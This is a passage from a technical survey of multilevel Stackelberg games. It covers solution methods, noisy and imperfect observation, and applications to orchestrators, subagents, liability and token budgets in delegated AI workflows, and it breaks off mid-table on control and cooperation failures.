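This theorem is about solving the approximate conditions. In the chain above, the method would converge to a target of 1.87, and the theorem does not bound the distance from there to 2.06. When costs are quadratic and constraints are linear, the approximation is exact and one full step solves the game. Otherwise, Khan and colleagues expect the approximation to be good when responses are close to linear, for example when robots have a strong quadratic penalty on control use and their motion is nearly linear.

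The method was fast in a test with three wheeled robots, in which a pursuer chased a target while a guard tried to keep the two apart. The robots replanned 93 times, looking one second ahead each time, and each solution took 13.6 ± 2.8 milliseconds. However, the test provides little evidence about deep hierarchies. Its formal description has only one leader-follower link, from guard to pursuer, although the text and a caption describe the guard's role differently. The costs were also quadratic and the motion model linear, so there were no higher derivatives to drop.

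The convoy simulation described earlier is a harder test. It has hundreds of variables, nonlinear vehicle motion and a collision penalty that isn't quadratic. The four hierarchies behind the earlier result were:

| Hierarchy | Who leads whom | Merging order |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | nobody | vehicle 3 ahead of vehicle 1 |
| Convoy chain | 1 leads 2, 2 leads 4 | vehicle 3 ahead of vehicle 1 |
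| Mixed | 1 leads 2 and 3, 2 leads 4 | vehicle 3 behind vehicle 1 |
| Full chain | 1 leads 3, 3 leads 2, 2 leads 4 | vehicle 3 behind vehicle 1 |

Vehicle 1 sped up to stay in front when it led vehicle 3 in the hierarchy, and yielded otherwise. No vehicles collided under any hierarchy. In ten runs from random starting positions under one hierarchy, the error in the equations fell as the theorem predicts.

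Khan and colleagues don't compare these results with exact equilibria, so the size of the approximation error in the convoy is unknown. They did reproduce the solution that an earlier, more specialised solver found for another chain, but that solver also ignores higher derivatives.

The method is restricted to trees, and it handles only equality constraints, so it can't yet represent a spending cap that an agent may stay below. Its solutions are local, so an agent might still do better with a very different choice. The method also needs every cost function as a smooth formula, which is a strong requirement if the agents are language models that act by writing text.

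### Sampling down the levels

Koirala and Laine's Monte Carlo method needs no derivatives above the bottom level. It starts from any choices that satisfy all the constraints and improves them in rounds.

1. The top agent generates $N$ random variations of its own choice and also keeps the current one, which gives $N+1$ candidates.
2. For each candidate, the next agent down generates $N+1$ candidates of its own, and so on down the levels.
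3. At the bottom, a standard solver computes the best response to each combination of choices.
4. On the way back up, each agent discards the candidates that break its constraints and returns the one it likes best.

The top agent's preferred candidate becomes the starting point for the next round. After the last round, the method returns whichever result from the final few rounds is best for the top agent.

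Koirala and Laine prove that the method converges to the solution if every agent has a unique best response, the solver always succeeds at the bottom level, and the numbers of samples and sampling rounds grow without limit. The proof also treats any local optimum as the agent's best response. A unique best response doesn't guarantee this, since a function with one global optimum can have other local optima, so the result covers only games without these other optima.

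One of Koirala and Laine's tests is a three-level toll game in which an operator sets tolls at two stations. Drivers at the first station can pay to use a toll road or continue for free to the second station, where they face a similar choice. Koirala and Laine worked out the exact solution for two versions. The method took about two minutes on each and came within 0.025% and 1.76% of the operator's true maximum income.

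These errors make the second solution look better than it is. In that version, drivers who respond optimally to a first toll of $t_1$ send a fraction $(2-t_1)/4$ of the traffic onto the toll road. The operator earns $t_1(2-t_1)/4$, which peaks at 0.25 when the toll is 1. The method returned a toll of 1.281 and an income of 0.254. This income exceeds the maximum only because the sampled drivers didn't respond quite optimally, and picking the best result for the operator tends to select such errors. If the operator actually charged 1.281, it would earn about 0.230, or 8% less than the maximum.

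Other general-purpose methods did much worse on the same game. An algorithm that optimises each level in turn found almost no income, and a genetic algorithm overestimated the income by 19% in one version of the game and by 192% in the other.

The cost multiplies with each level, because every candidate at one level leads to $N+1$ candidates at the next. Koirala and Laine timed 50 rounds on a game that can have any number of levels:

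| Levels | Time with $N = 3$ | Time with $N = 6$ | Bottom-level solutions per round with $N = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 s | 2.3 s | 7 |
| 3 | 3.8 s | 11.9 s | 49 |
| 4 | 10.0 s | 77 s | 343 |
| 5 | 30 s | 1,357 s | 2,401 |
| 6 | 97 s | 10,939 s | 16,807 |

With six levels and six samples, the calculation took about three hours. Koirala and Laine note that the game generally reduces to a single optimisation problem. That makes the game easy to solve, so the time comes from the nested sampling. If a subagent had to do a piece of work for each bottom-level solution, the 50 rounds would take about 840,000 pieces of work.

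### Following gradients through the levels

Gradient methods improve a choice by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. They scale to problems with many variables, but in a hierarchy the top agent's gradient depends on how the levels below respond.

Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021), in *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, replace each follower's optimisation with a fixed number $T$ of gradient steps. The result of those steps is an explicit function of the choices above, so the leader can differentiate it with the chain rule. In the quadratic chain, suppose the worker starts at 0 and uses a step size of 1/8. After $T$ steps its output is

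$$x_3 = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^T}\right)\frac{x_2}{2}.$$

With three steps, the orchestrator plans for a slope of 7/16 instead of 1/2, and the error halves with each further step.

Sato and colleagues prove that the best solutions of the approximate game approach those of the original as $T$ grows. They assume unique and bounded responses, continuous costs, a compact set of choices for the top agent, and $T$-step responses that converge uniformly. For a fixed $T$, they also prove that small enough gradient steps lead to a stationary point, where the slope of the top agent's cost is zero or only a limit on its choice prevents further improvement. But a stationary point of the approximate game may not be its best solution, so the two results don't guarantee that the method finds an equilibrium.

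Sato and colleagues' bound on the running time contains the factor $p^n n!$ for $n$ levels and some constant $p > 1$, multiplied by the number of steps and variables at successive levels. The bound is polynomial in the number of steps and variables when the number of levels is fixed, but they recommend the method only when $n$ is small. Only the top agent can have constraints.

The method was tested on a three-level machine-learning problem. The top level chooses how strongly to penalise large model parameters, an attacker then alters the training data, and the bottom level fits the model. On a diabetes dataset with noise added to the test data, the fitted model had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.06 for a two-level version without the attacker. The improvement was much smaller on wine data (0.722 compared with 0.728 for red wine).

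Giovannelli and colleagues put the attacker at the bottom instead, after the model's parameters, and report better results with this order. Their method handles objectives that can only be estimated from samples, as in most machine learning, and is the first such method with a convergence proof for three levels. For each step of the top agent, the middle agent takes $J$ steps, and for each of those the bottom agent takes $K$ steps.

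Giovannelli and colleagues prove that after $I$ top-level steps, the average squared gradient is at most proportional to $J/\sqrt{I}$ if $K$ is at least of order $J^3I$. With $J = 10$ and $I = 10{,}000$, that is ten million bottom-level steps for every middle-level step, up to a constant factor. The bottom level needs this precision because its errors affect the gradients of both levels above. In their experiments, they instead added lower-level steps whenever progress slowed.

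The theorem also assumes that the bottom agent's cost is strongly convex (its upward curvature never falls below some positive value), and that the middle agent's cost is too after substituting in the bottom agent's response. The second condition is hard to guarantee, but it holds if the middle agent's original cost is strongly convex and the bottom agent's response is linear. *Towards Differentiable Multilevel Optimization* (2024) gives a gradient formula for any number of levels, again assuming convexity and unique responses at the lower levels.

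In their experiments, Giovannelli and colleagues also compared a version of their method that computes third derivatives with two that approximate the terms containing them. When all the objective functions were quadratic and there was no noise, the third derivatives were zero and the full version was fastest. It was slowest when the bottom-level objective function had fourth powers. With noise, the most reliable version was one that approximated the terms by automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to a program.

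*Trilevel and Multilevel Optimization using Monotone Operator Theory* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee for a special class of three-level problems in which all levels share a single variable. The bottom level determines which values are optimal for it, the middle level selects the best of those by its own criterion, and the top level chooses from what remains. If all the cost functions are convex, the paper's method converges to an optimal solution. But superiors in this model can only choose among options that their subordinates rank equally, so it describes ranked priorities better than delegation.

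### Networks of optimisation problems

*Mathematical Program Networks* (Laine, 2024) treats each agent's problem as a node in a network, with arrows from leaders to their direct followers. An agent can have several direct leaders, which the trees in Khan and colleagues' method don't allow. The only restriction is that the arrows can't form a loop. If two agents each led the other, the definition of their best responses would be circular, and almost any set of choices could count as an equilibrium.

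Laine's algorithm handles networks with convex quadratic objectives and linear constraints, including inequalities. The inequalities can put kinks in agents' responses, but each agent's set of optimal outcomes is always a union of flat-faced regions, as in linear games. There can be too many regions to list, so the algorithm computes only those that touch the current point.

Suppose a leader chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2 + y^2$, and a follower then chooses $y \ge 0$ to minimise $(y-x)^2$. The follower chooses $y = x$ if $x$ is positive and $y = 0$ otherwise.

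1. Start at $x = -3$ and $y = 4$. The follower's choice isn't optimal, so the algorithm changes it to $y = 0$.
2. Near this point, the follower keeps choosing 0. Within the region where it does so, the leader's best choice is $x = 0$.
3. The new point is at the kink, where a second region begins in which $y = x$. The algorithm checks both regions, finds that the leader can't improve in either, and stops.

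In larger networks, the algorithm works upwards from the lowest agents and returns to the bottom whenever a higher agent wants to change its choice. It can cycle forever, so the software has to detect repeated points. It may also pass through points where an enormous number of regions meet, even if the equilibrium lies in only one. Like Khan and colleagues' method, it finds local equilibria.

Laine compared all 47 essentially different networks of four agents in 50,000 random games. Each agent places a point on a plane and aims to be close to its own target and to have the others in particular positions relative to it. Every hierarchy gave agents a lower average cost than simultaneous play did.

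| Agent's position | Reduction in average cost | Rank among the 47 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Top of a four-level chain | 6.24% | 1 |
| Bottom of a four-level chain | 5.19% | 7 |
| Sole leader of three equal followers | 4.64% | 11 |

So an agent was better off at the bottom of a full chain than as the only leader above three equals, though Laine limits this conclusion to one type of game. In the quantity game with four firms, by contrast, a firm leading three equal followers earned twice as much as one going first in a chain. The results probably differ because Laine's agents care about where they are relative to one another, which makes coordination much of their problem, whereas the firms compete for a fixed market.

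*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to games over time in which each agent observes only some of the others. The method gives every agent a separate node for each time step. If agent A observes agent B, an arrow runs from B's current node to A's next one. Because all the arrows point forward in time, three agents can observe each other in a circle without creating a loop. With quadratic costs and linear dynamics, the first-order conditions reduce to a system of equations whose solution is a Nash equilibrium. The method doesn't cover chains of leaders and followers who move within the same time step.

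### Conditions, methods and guarantees

"Global" in the table means that no agent could do better with any other choice, near or far, given the responses below it.

| Conditions | Method | Guarantee | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic costs, linear equality constraints, strictly convex costs after substitution | Substitution from the bottom | Exact and global | Few real problems fit |
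| Convex quadratic costs, linear inequality constraints, no loops | Laine | Local equilibrium if the search ends | Number of regions, possible cycling |
| Smooth costs, equality constraints, one direct leader per agent | Khan and colleagues | Local and approximate, exact in the quadratic case | Unknown approximation error |
| Unique responses, reliable solver at the bottom | Koirala and Laine | Convergence with unlimited samples, otherwise approximate | Cost multiplies with each level |
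| Smooth costs, unique responses, constraints only at the top | Sato and colleagues | Stationary point of an approximate game | Cost grows quickly with depth |
| Three levels, strongly convex lower problems, noisy estimates | Giovannelli and colleagues | Approximate stationary point | Very many bottom-level steps in theory |
| Convex costs, one variable shared by all levels | *Trilevel and Multilevel Optimization using Monotone Operator Theory* | Global | Superiors can only break ties |

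## What if subordinates do not observe or optimise perfectly?

So far, we have assumed that every follower sees exactly what its superiors chose and responds with its best option. But a real subagent may misread an instruction or receive a garbled summary of it, and it may settle for work slightly below its best. Superiors may also be wrong about how their subordinates will respond.

### Noisy observation

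Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, challenged the first-mover advantage with a small game in which the leader produces a large or medium quantity and the follower a medium or small one. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: small | Follower: medium |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: medium | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with medium whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also medium, and both get 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees its choice, the leader commits to large, the follower answers with small, and the leader gets 5.

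Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. The only equilibrium in definite actions is then the one from simultaneous play, in which both get 4. The leader cannot always choose large in equilibrium, because the follower would know this before any signal arrived, treat a "medium" signal as an error, and choose small anyway. The leader could then switch to medium and collect 6.

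The size of the error doesn't matter here, because a follower that is already certain of the leader's choice learns nothing from the signal. Bagwell shows in general that the noisy game has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibria as the simultaneous game, provided the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding players who randomise. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader chooses large with probability 0.99. A "medium" signal then has two equally likely explanations: either the leader chose large and the signal was wrong, or the leader chose medium and the signal was right. The follower gains 1 from the correct response in both cases, so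 it is indifferent and can randomise. If the signal is wrong with probability $\eta$, the follower answers a "medium" signal with small with probability

$$\frac{1-4\eta}{2-4\eta},$$

which is about 0.49 when $\eta = 0.01$. It answers with medium just often enough to remove the leader's gain from switching. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost the full value of commitment.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes every equilibrium of the example. The one near the Stackelberg outcome exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. When the signal is wrong 1% of the time, there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large only 1% of the time and gets a payoff of about 4.01.

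### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Studies of learning are less favourable to the leader. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) examine populations of players who adjust their behaviour over time, using payoffs that create the same incentives as Bagwell's. Under most of the learning rules they consider, play that starts close enough to the no-commitment equilibrium converges to it, even when the noise is tiny. In one large class of rules with occasional random experiments, this equilibrium is the only long-run outcome once the population exceeds $1/\eta$, or 100 players when the error $\eta$ is 1%. Only a rule in which players continuously move towards their exact best response always leads to the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome.

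People in a laboratory did better than this suggests. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a game with the same incentives for five rounds, each against a new opponent. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose the large quantity.

| Round | No error | 1% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
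| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With noise, leaders moved towards commitment. Huck and Müller suspect this difference arose because some leaders in the group without errors got bored. Followers mostly trusted the signal. In the 10% group, they answered 49 of 52 "large" signals with small and 41 of 48 "medium" signals with medium. This was sensible because only about half the leaders' choices were large, so a "medium" signal was right about nine times in ten. Bagwell's argument applies only if the follower is sure of the leader's choice in advance, and these followers had no reason to be.

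Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph that an unreliable leader can restore commitment in the same way. Suppose the leader intends to choose large but chooses medium by mistake 2% of the time, while the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A "medium" signal is now more likely to result from the leader's mistake than from an error in the signal, so the follower responds with medium. The leader then prefers to aim for large, and neither player has to randomise deliberately. The output of language models usually varies from run to run, so an orchestrating agent may resemble this leader more than Bagwell's.

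Commitment can also lose its value if observing the leader takes effort, as when a subagent has to use tokens to read a long policy. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to look, but if it doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep its commitment. In Bagwell's example, randomising again solves the problem. If looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01, the leader can choose medium 1% of the time while the follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses small, which gives the leader a payoff of 5. But *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity and price competition, if looking reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. Commitment regains its value if players are boundedly rational, for instance if they choose better options more often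 but not always.

The result also depends on whether the follower can choose how precise its signal is. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest in which the follower pays for that precision and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

### Noise with more players and longer chains

The results of Bagwell and of van Damme and Hurkens concern one leader and one follower. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) allows any number of players but only two stages. It shows that for generic payoffs (those without exact coincidences such as ties), at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

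A third level can create such coincidences. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) adds a supplier that sets the price of something the leader needs before it can act. Mixed equilibria of the noisy game then no longer approximate the outcome with perfect observation, probably because the supplier raises its price until the leader is indifferent about buying. A principal that sets an orchestrator's terms as tightly as possible would also leave the orchestrator indifferent, so the reassuring result for two levels may not carry over to delegation chains.

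Errors also accumulate as a message passes down. Suppose Bagwell's follower receives the signal through several intermediaries, each of which reverses it 10% of the time and has no stake in the outcome. With three intermediaries, the signal is wrong 24.4% of the time, which is below the 25% limit for the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome to exist. With four, it is wrong 29.5% of the time, and that equilibrium no longer exists.

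### Nearly optimal followers

Followers that observe everything can still cause large losses if they optimise slightly imperfectly. The clearest case is the three-level version of Sugishita and Carvalho's four-level example, in which the top agent can approach its best value but never reach it. The top agent minimises $x_3 - x_1$, and the bottom agent minimises $\min\{x_3,\,2-x_1-x_3\}$. Suppose the top agent settles for $x_1 = 1-\varepsilon$.

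| | Bottom agent chooses $x_3 = 0$ | Bottom agent chooses $x_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom agent's cost | $0$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Top agent's cost | $-1+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

If the bottom agent switches $x_3$ from 0 to 1, it loses only $\varepsilon$, while the top agent loses 1. The closer the top agent gets to its best value, the less the bottom agent loses by switching. The middle agent prefers $x_3 = 1$, so an orchestrator in the middle position would need to offer the worker only a tiny inducement to switch.

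The payment chain from earlier is less fragile. If the worker gives up 0.001, about 3% of its payoff, it can lower output by about 0.045, which reduces the principal's payoff by 0.022, or 18%. The principal still loses far more than the worker, but its loss approaches zero as the worker gets closer to optimal, whereas in the linear example the loss stays at 1.

Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, study a way for leaders to protect themselves. With two levels, let $v$ be the follower's optimal response to $x$, let $f$ be its cost, and let $\delta$ be the largest loss that it might accept. The near-optimal set is

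$$Z(x;\delta) = \{\,y \text{ allowed} : f(x,y) \le f(x,v) + \delta\,\}.$$

The leader minimises its cost $F(x,v)$ as before, but its constraints must now hold for every response in $Z(x;\delta)$ as well as for $v$.

For example, suppose an orchestrator sets a target $x$ for token use and wants $x$ to be as high as possible, but actual use $y$ must not exceed 1. The subagent's loss is $(y-x)^2$. If the subagent optimises exactly, the orchestrator can set $x = 1$. If the subagent may accept a loss of up to 0.01, its use can exceed the target by up to 0.1, so the orchestrator has to set $x = 0.9$.

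This version protects the leader's constraints but not its cost. A stricter version minimises the highest cost that any near-optimal response could cause. It reduces to pessimistic tie-breaking when $\delta = 0$.

In the three-level example, only the stricter version helps, because the top agent has no constraint that involves $x_3$. If $\delta = 0.05$ and the top agent chooses $x_1 = 0.99$, it aims for a cost of $-0.99$ but could end up with 0.01. If it chooses $x_1 = 0.94$ instead, switching to $x_3 = 1$ would raise the bottom agent's cost by 0.06, more than it accepts, so the top agent's cost is at most $-0.89$. Protection doesn't restore an equilibrium, though. The top agent can bring its worst-case cost as close to $-0.90$ as it likes by raising $x_1$ towards 0.95, but at 0.95 the bottom agent would accept the switch again.

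### What protection does to complexity

The robust problem can be written as a game with an added adversary for each of the leader's constraints. Each adversary picks the near-optimal response that violates its constraint most or, if none violates it, the one that comes closest. The adversaries add a level to the game, which would normally move the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

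Besançon and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the robust problem stays in the same complexity class as the original. Each adversary solves the follower's problem with a different objective and one more constraint. To check a proposed solution, one solves the follower's problem and then each adversary's problem separately, so robustness adds more problems to solve but no deeper nesting.

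The follower's problem has to remain as easy after these changes as it was before. A linear program does, because adding a linear constraint leaves it a linear program. Some problems with yes-or-no choices can become harder, such as assigning tasks to subagents at the lowest total cost, where an extra constraint can destroy the structure that makes the problem easy. Protection can also raise the complexity of a convex two-level problem if the leader's constraint is a convex, curved function of the follower's choice, because the adversary then has to maximise a convex function, which is NP-hard in general.

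Two of the theorems cover any number of levels. One lets the agent at level 2 deviate while everyone below it optimises. The other lets the bottom agent deviate and requires every agent above to guard against it. Both assume that no agent's continuous choices appear in the problems of the agents below, so they don't cover the example above, where the continuous choice $x_1$ enters the bottom agent's cost. Besançon and colleagues make this assumption to exclude games whose best value can't be reached.

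### Beliefs about how the other agent reasons

A leader that protects itself this way must still know the follower's payoff. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) drops this requirement for a game between two agents that use language models. The leader chooses a prompt $x$ for its own model, which generates a message $m$. The follower reads $m$ and chooses a prompt $y$ for its own model, which generates an action. The agents choose only the prompts, and the models' outputs are random. If the leader knew the follower's model, information and way of choosing prompts, this would be an ordinary Stackelberg game with prompts as the choices.

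Without that knowledge, the leader relies on a conjecture. It has a family of possible response models, each labelled by a parameter $\xi$ and giving the probability of every action after every message. In a conjectural reasoning equilibrium, the leader's prompt $x^*$ and conjecture $\xi^*$ satisfy two conditions:

- The prompt $x^*$ gives the leader its highest expected payoff if the follower behaves as $\xi^*$ predicts.
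- Among the models in the family, $\xi^*$ is the closest to the follower's actual behaviour, averaged over the messages that $x^*$ generates. Zhu measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The follower still chooses its best prompt after each message. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader correctly predicts the follower's response to every message, including messages the leader never sends. Here, the prediction only has to fit the responses to messages the leader actually sends, and only as well as the family allows.

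A leader can therefore get stuck with a wrong belief. Suppose a subagent succeeds 60% of the time after a short instruction and 90% of the time after a detailed one. A success is worth 1 to the orchestrator, and writing a detailed instruction reduces its payoff by 0.1, so the detailed instruction is better, with an expected payoff of 0.8 compared with 0.6. Suppose also that the orchestrator considers two conjectures, the truth and the belief that the success rate is always 60%. If it sends only short instructions, both conjectures fit its observations perfectly. Under the false one, a detailed instruction would yield only 0.5, so the short instruction and the false belief form an equilibrium. The detailed instruction and the true belief form another. If the orchestrator sometimes wrote a detailed instruction by accident, the truth would fit better and the first equilibrium would disappear.

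There may also be no equilibrium, and Zhu doesn't prove that one exists. Suppose short and detailed instructions cost the same and both actually succeed 60% of the time. The orchestrator considers only two conjectures, that short instructions succeed 60% of the time and detailed ones 90%, or the reverse. If it sends short instructions, the results fit the first conjecture, so it expects detailed ones to do better. But once it sends detailed instructions, the results fit the second conjecture and it expects short ones to do better, so neither choice is an equilibrium.

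Zhu also states that all of the follower's optimal prompts lead to the same behaviour. This fails if two prompts lead to different actions that give the follower the same payoff, so ties remain a problem.

Zhu's main contribution is the definitions, which a phishing email illustrates with assumed rather than measured probabilities.

The definitions cover only two agents. With three levels, a principal could treat everyone below it as a single follower and fit a conjecture linking its instructions to the final output. But the orchestrator would be fitting a conjecture about its own subagents at the same time. Each time the orchestrator revised that conjecture, its instructions to the subagents could change, and so could the behaviour the principal was trying to predict. A three-level equilibrium would need both conjectures to be consistent at once, and Zhu gives no conditions under which that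 is possible.

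## What have studies of delegating AI agents found?

Most studies that apply Stackelberg games to AI agents model only two levels. Some prove theorems about a model, some simulate random games, and some test real language models. The studies that test language models report lower costs or better results, but none separates the effect of the game from that of the rest of the system.

### Liability and the number of handoffs

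A developer building a workflow from AI agents must decide how many pieces to split it into. Each handoff between agents can lose context, add auditing work and blur who is responsible for the result. In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino (2026) studies how finely developers split workflows when some of these problems fall on other people.

The game has two levels of decision-makers. A regulator commits to a liability share $\gamma \in (0, 1]$, which sets how much of the harm from handoffs the developers bear. The developers then choose where to insert boundaries in a fixed sequence of steps, each of which creates a handoff. The AI agents that carry out the steps make no decisions in the model, however long the chain is.

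Hoshino proves the following about the developers' choices.

- For every $\gamma$, the developers play an exact potential game, in which a potential of the kind described earlier tracks each developer's whole payoff. With finitely many places for a boundary, developers who keep making improvements one at a time must end at an equilibrium, because the potential rises each time.
- If the number of handoffs can vary continuously, there is a unique interior equilibrium, with neither the fewest nor the most handoffs possible.
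- If $\gamma < 1$, the equilibrium has strictly more handoffs than is best for society.

A simplified model with one developer behaves in the same way. Suppose $d$ handoffs create a value of $a\sqrt{d}$ and cost society $cd$, of which the developer bears $\gamma cd$. The best number for society is $a^2/4c^2$, but the developer chooses $1/\gamma^2$ times as many. The fraction of the best attainable welfare that this wastes is

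$$\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)^2.$$

At $\gamma = 0.8$, the developer uses 56% more handoffs than it should and loses about 6% of the welfare. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it uses four times as many as it should and loses all of the welfare. The fraction lost does not depend on $a$ or $c$. Hoshino's formula for the full model also does not depend on the workflow's size, the agents' productivity or the scale of the handoff costs.

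Setting $\gamma = 1$ would prevent the waste, but enforcing liability is costly. Hoshino's regulator therefore raises $\gamma$ until the welfare gained from a further increase equals the extra enforcement cost. Suppose enforcement in the simplified model costs a fraction $k\gamma$ of the best attainable welfare. For small $k$, the best $\gamma$ is about $1-k/2$ and the remaining waste is about $k^2/4$, so halving $k$ cuts the waste to about a quarter. Hoshino proves that the loss in the full model is also quadratic in the enforcement cost.

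These results are theorems that assume a regulator can find the responsible developer. Srinivasan (2026) describes how this becomes hard when agents from several companies call one another at run time. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that the AI was to blame, but doesn't settle which of the companies loses that defence. A company may not know which agents worked on its behalf. The kind of fault can also change along the chain, which a single share $\gamma$ doesn't capture. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that a person who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, while an agent's own choice of further agents more likely raises a question of negligent supervision.

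### Steering an agent through its budget

Wang's resource-aware framework also has two levels. The controller sets a quality target and a token subsidy, which influence how much the executor spends on context, prompts and tools. The controller's payoff rises with the tokens saved relative to a reference policy. It falls if quality drops below a threshold, if the executor spends heavily when the budget is low, or if the target or subsidy changes abruptly.

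Wang proves four results about the model, each with its own conditions.

1. An equilibrium exists for a single turn under the conditions of the earlier existence result for two levels.
2. The executor has a unique best response that changes smoothly with the signal if its payoff is strongly concave. If the curvature is at least $\mu$ and a unit change in the signal shifts the payoff's slope by at most $L$, the response moves by at most $L/\mu$.
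3. Replacing an action with the nearest one in a permitted range costs the controller at most a constant times the distance between them, if its payoff changes at a bounded rate.
4. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in a simulator whose value estimates are off by at most $\delta$, it is within $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ of optimal in reality. The simulator could overrate the chosen policy by $\delta$ and underrate the best one by $\delta$.

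Wang says these results don't certify the trained system. The executor's payoff has a kink where quality meets the target, so the smoothness condition fails as written. Wang also doesn't estimate $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. The simulator's quality scores had almost no correlation with real ones (0.028), so $\delta$ may well be large.

The main test used a real language model for 300 turns, divided equally among five policies, with another language model judging quality.

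| Policy | Tokens per turn | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Middle setting | 933.7 | 0.888 |
| Conservative baseline | 703.8 | 0.899 |
| Task-aware controller, unrepaired | 263.5 | 0.824 |
| Basic controller, repaired | 581.1 | 0.894 |
| Task-aware controller, repaired | 817.2 | 0.904 |

The repaired basic controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than the conservative baseline, a statistically significant difference. Quality did not differ significantly between the two, though Wang notes that this doesn't prove it was equal.

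"Repaired" means the software moves each action into a range that worked in earlier trials. Without this repair, the basic controller chose actions outside the safety thresholds 79.7% of the time. In a replay of past work, the repaired controller gave coding tasks too few tools, and correcting this lowered the estimated savings from 47.2% to 34.9%.

I would be cautious about crediting the game with the 17.4%.

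In the test, a policy trained to imitate rule-of-thumb demonstrations made the executor's choices. Wang says these demonstrations are not observed best responses. After repair, the controller's average settings were low for context and tools and fairly high for prompt detail. Fixed settings at those averages might have saved as much.

A superior can also offer a share of the result. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal sees only the finished work, while the agent privately chooses which model to run and how many tokens to spend. The paper derives the share at which the agent switches models and the principal's best contract. For example, suppose a cheap model produces work worth 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, and a better one produces work worth 0.9 at a cost of 0.25. The agent uses the better model only if the agent's share is above 1/2, which leaves the principal at most 0.45.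 A share of 1/6 is just enough for the agent to accept the job and use the cheap model, and the principal keeps 0.5. So the principal offers the smaller share, even though the better model creates more value after costs (0.65 compared with 0.5).

### Dividing the work

An orchestrator also has to choose how to divide a task. In Chen and colleagues' two-level game, the leader makes this choice. Each worker's payoff depends only on its own subtask, so its best choice is the same whatever the other workers do. Any coordination has to come from how the orchestrator divides the task.

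Suppose there are $N$ workers, each subtask interacts with at most $d$ others, and each interaction changes the overall result by at most $\kappa$. Let $J$ be the total value if every worker did its own subtask as well as possible and the interactions had no effect. Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium result is worth at least

$$J - \tfrac52\,N d\,\kappa.$$

Each worker may stop up to $2d\kappa$ short of its best, and there are at most $Nd/2$ interactions, each of which can lower the result by $\kappa$. With four workers and $\kappa = 0.05$, the guaranteed result is $J - 0.5$ if each subtask interacts with one other, and $J - 1.5$ if each interacts with all three others. An orchestrator may therefore do better with slightly harder subtasks that have fewer interactions.

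Chen and colleagues tested a system on 500 software-repair tasks. Its two workers shared written notes about what they had learned, and the system kept a new note only if results on an external check improved. With the model Kimi K2.5, it solved 72.2% of the tasks. A version that kept every note solved 58.4%, less than the 70.8% publicly reported for a single worker using the same model. In a controlled comparison in which both used a DeepSeek model, the full system solved 71.4% and a single worker solved 68.2%.

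The large difference comes from checking the notes, and another theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose the same note would help in one environment and do harm in another. A judge that can run the code can tell the environments apart, but one that reads only the text must treat the note the same way in both, so it can't improve the results in both. An orchestrator that only reads its subagents' reports has the same problem, however capable it is.

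*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the leader-follower idea to training. A leader chooses which instructions a group of language models practises on, favouring those where the models' answers have recently differed in useful ways. The models answer, judge one another and learn from the judgments. In tests on three groups of models and 12 benchmarks, this method had the highest average score in every group, up to 7.4% above the best alternative training method.

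But the leader learns from past rewards and doesn't predict how the models will respond to a different selection. Hahn and colleagues describe their equilibrium as a point where neither side can improve given the other's current behaviour, which is a Nash equilibrium rather than a Stackelberg equilibrium. The results support choosing instructions adaptively, but the study doesn't test the value of commitment.

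### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes failures of control, in which an agent serves its principal badly, from failures of cooperation, in which agents work badly together even if each serves its principal faithfully. In the paper's model, each principal has one agent, and the agents choose simultaneously. The principals take no actions, so there is no leader.

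Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between the Autobahn and a beachfront road.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
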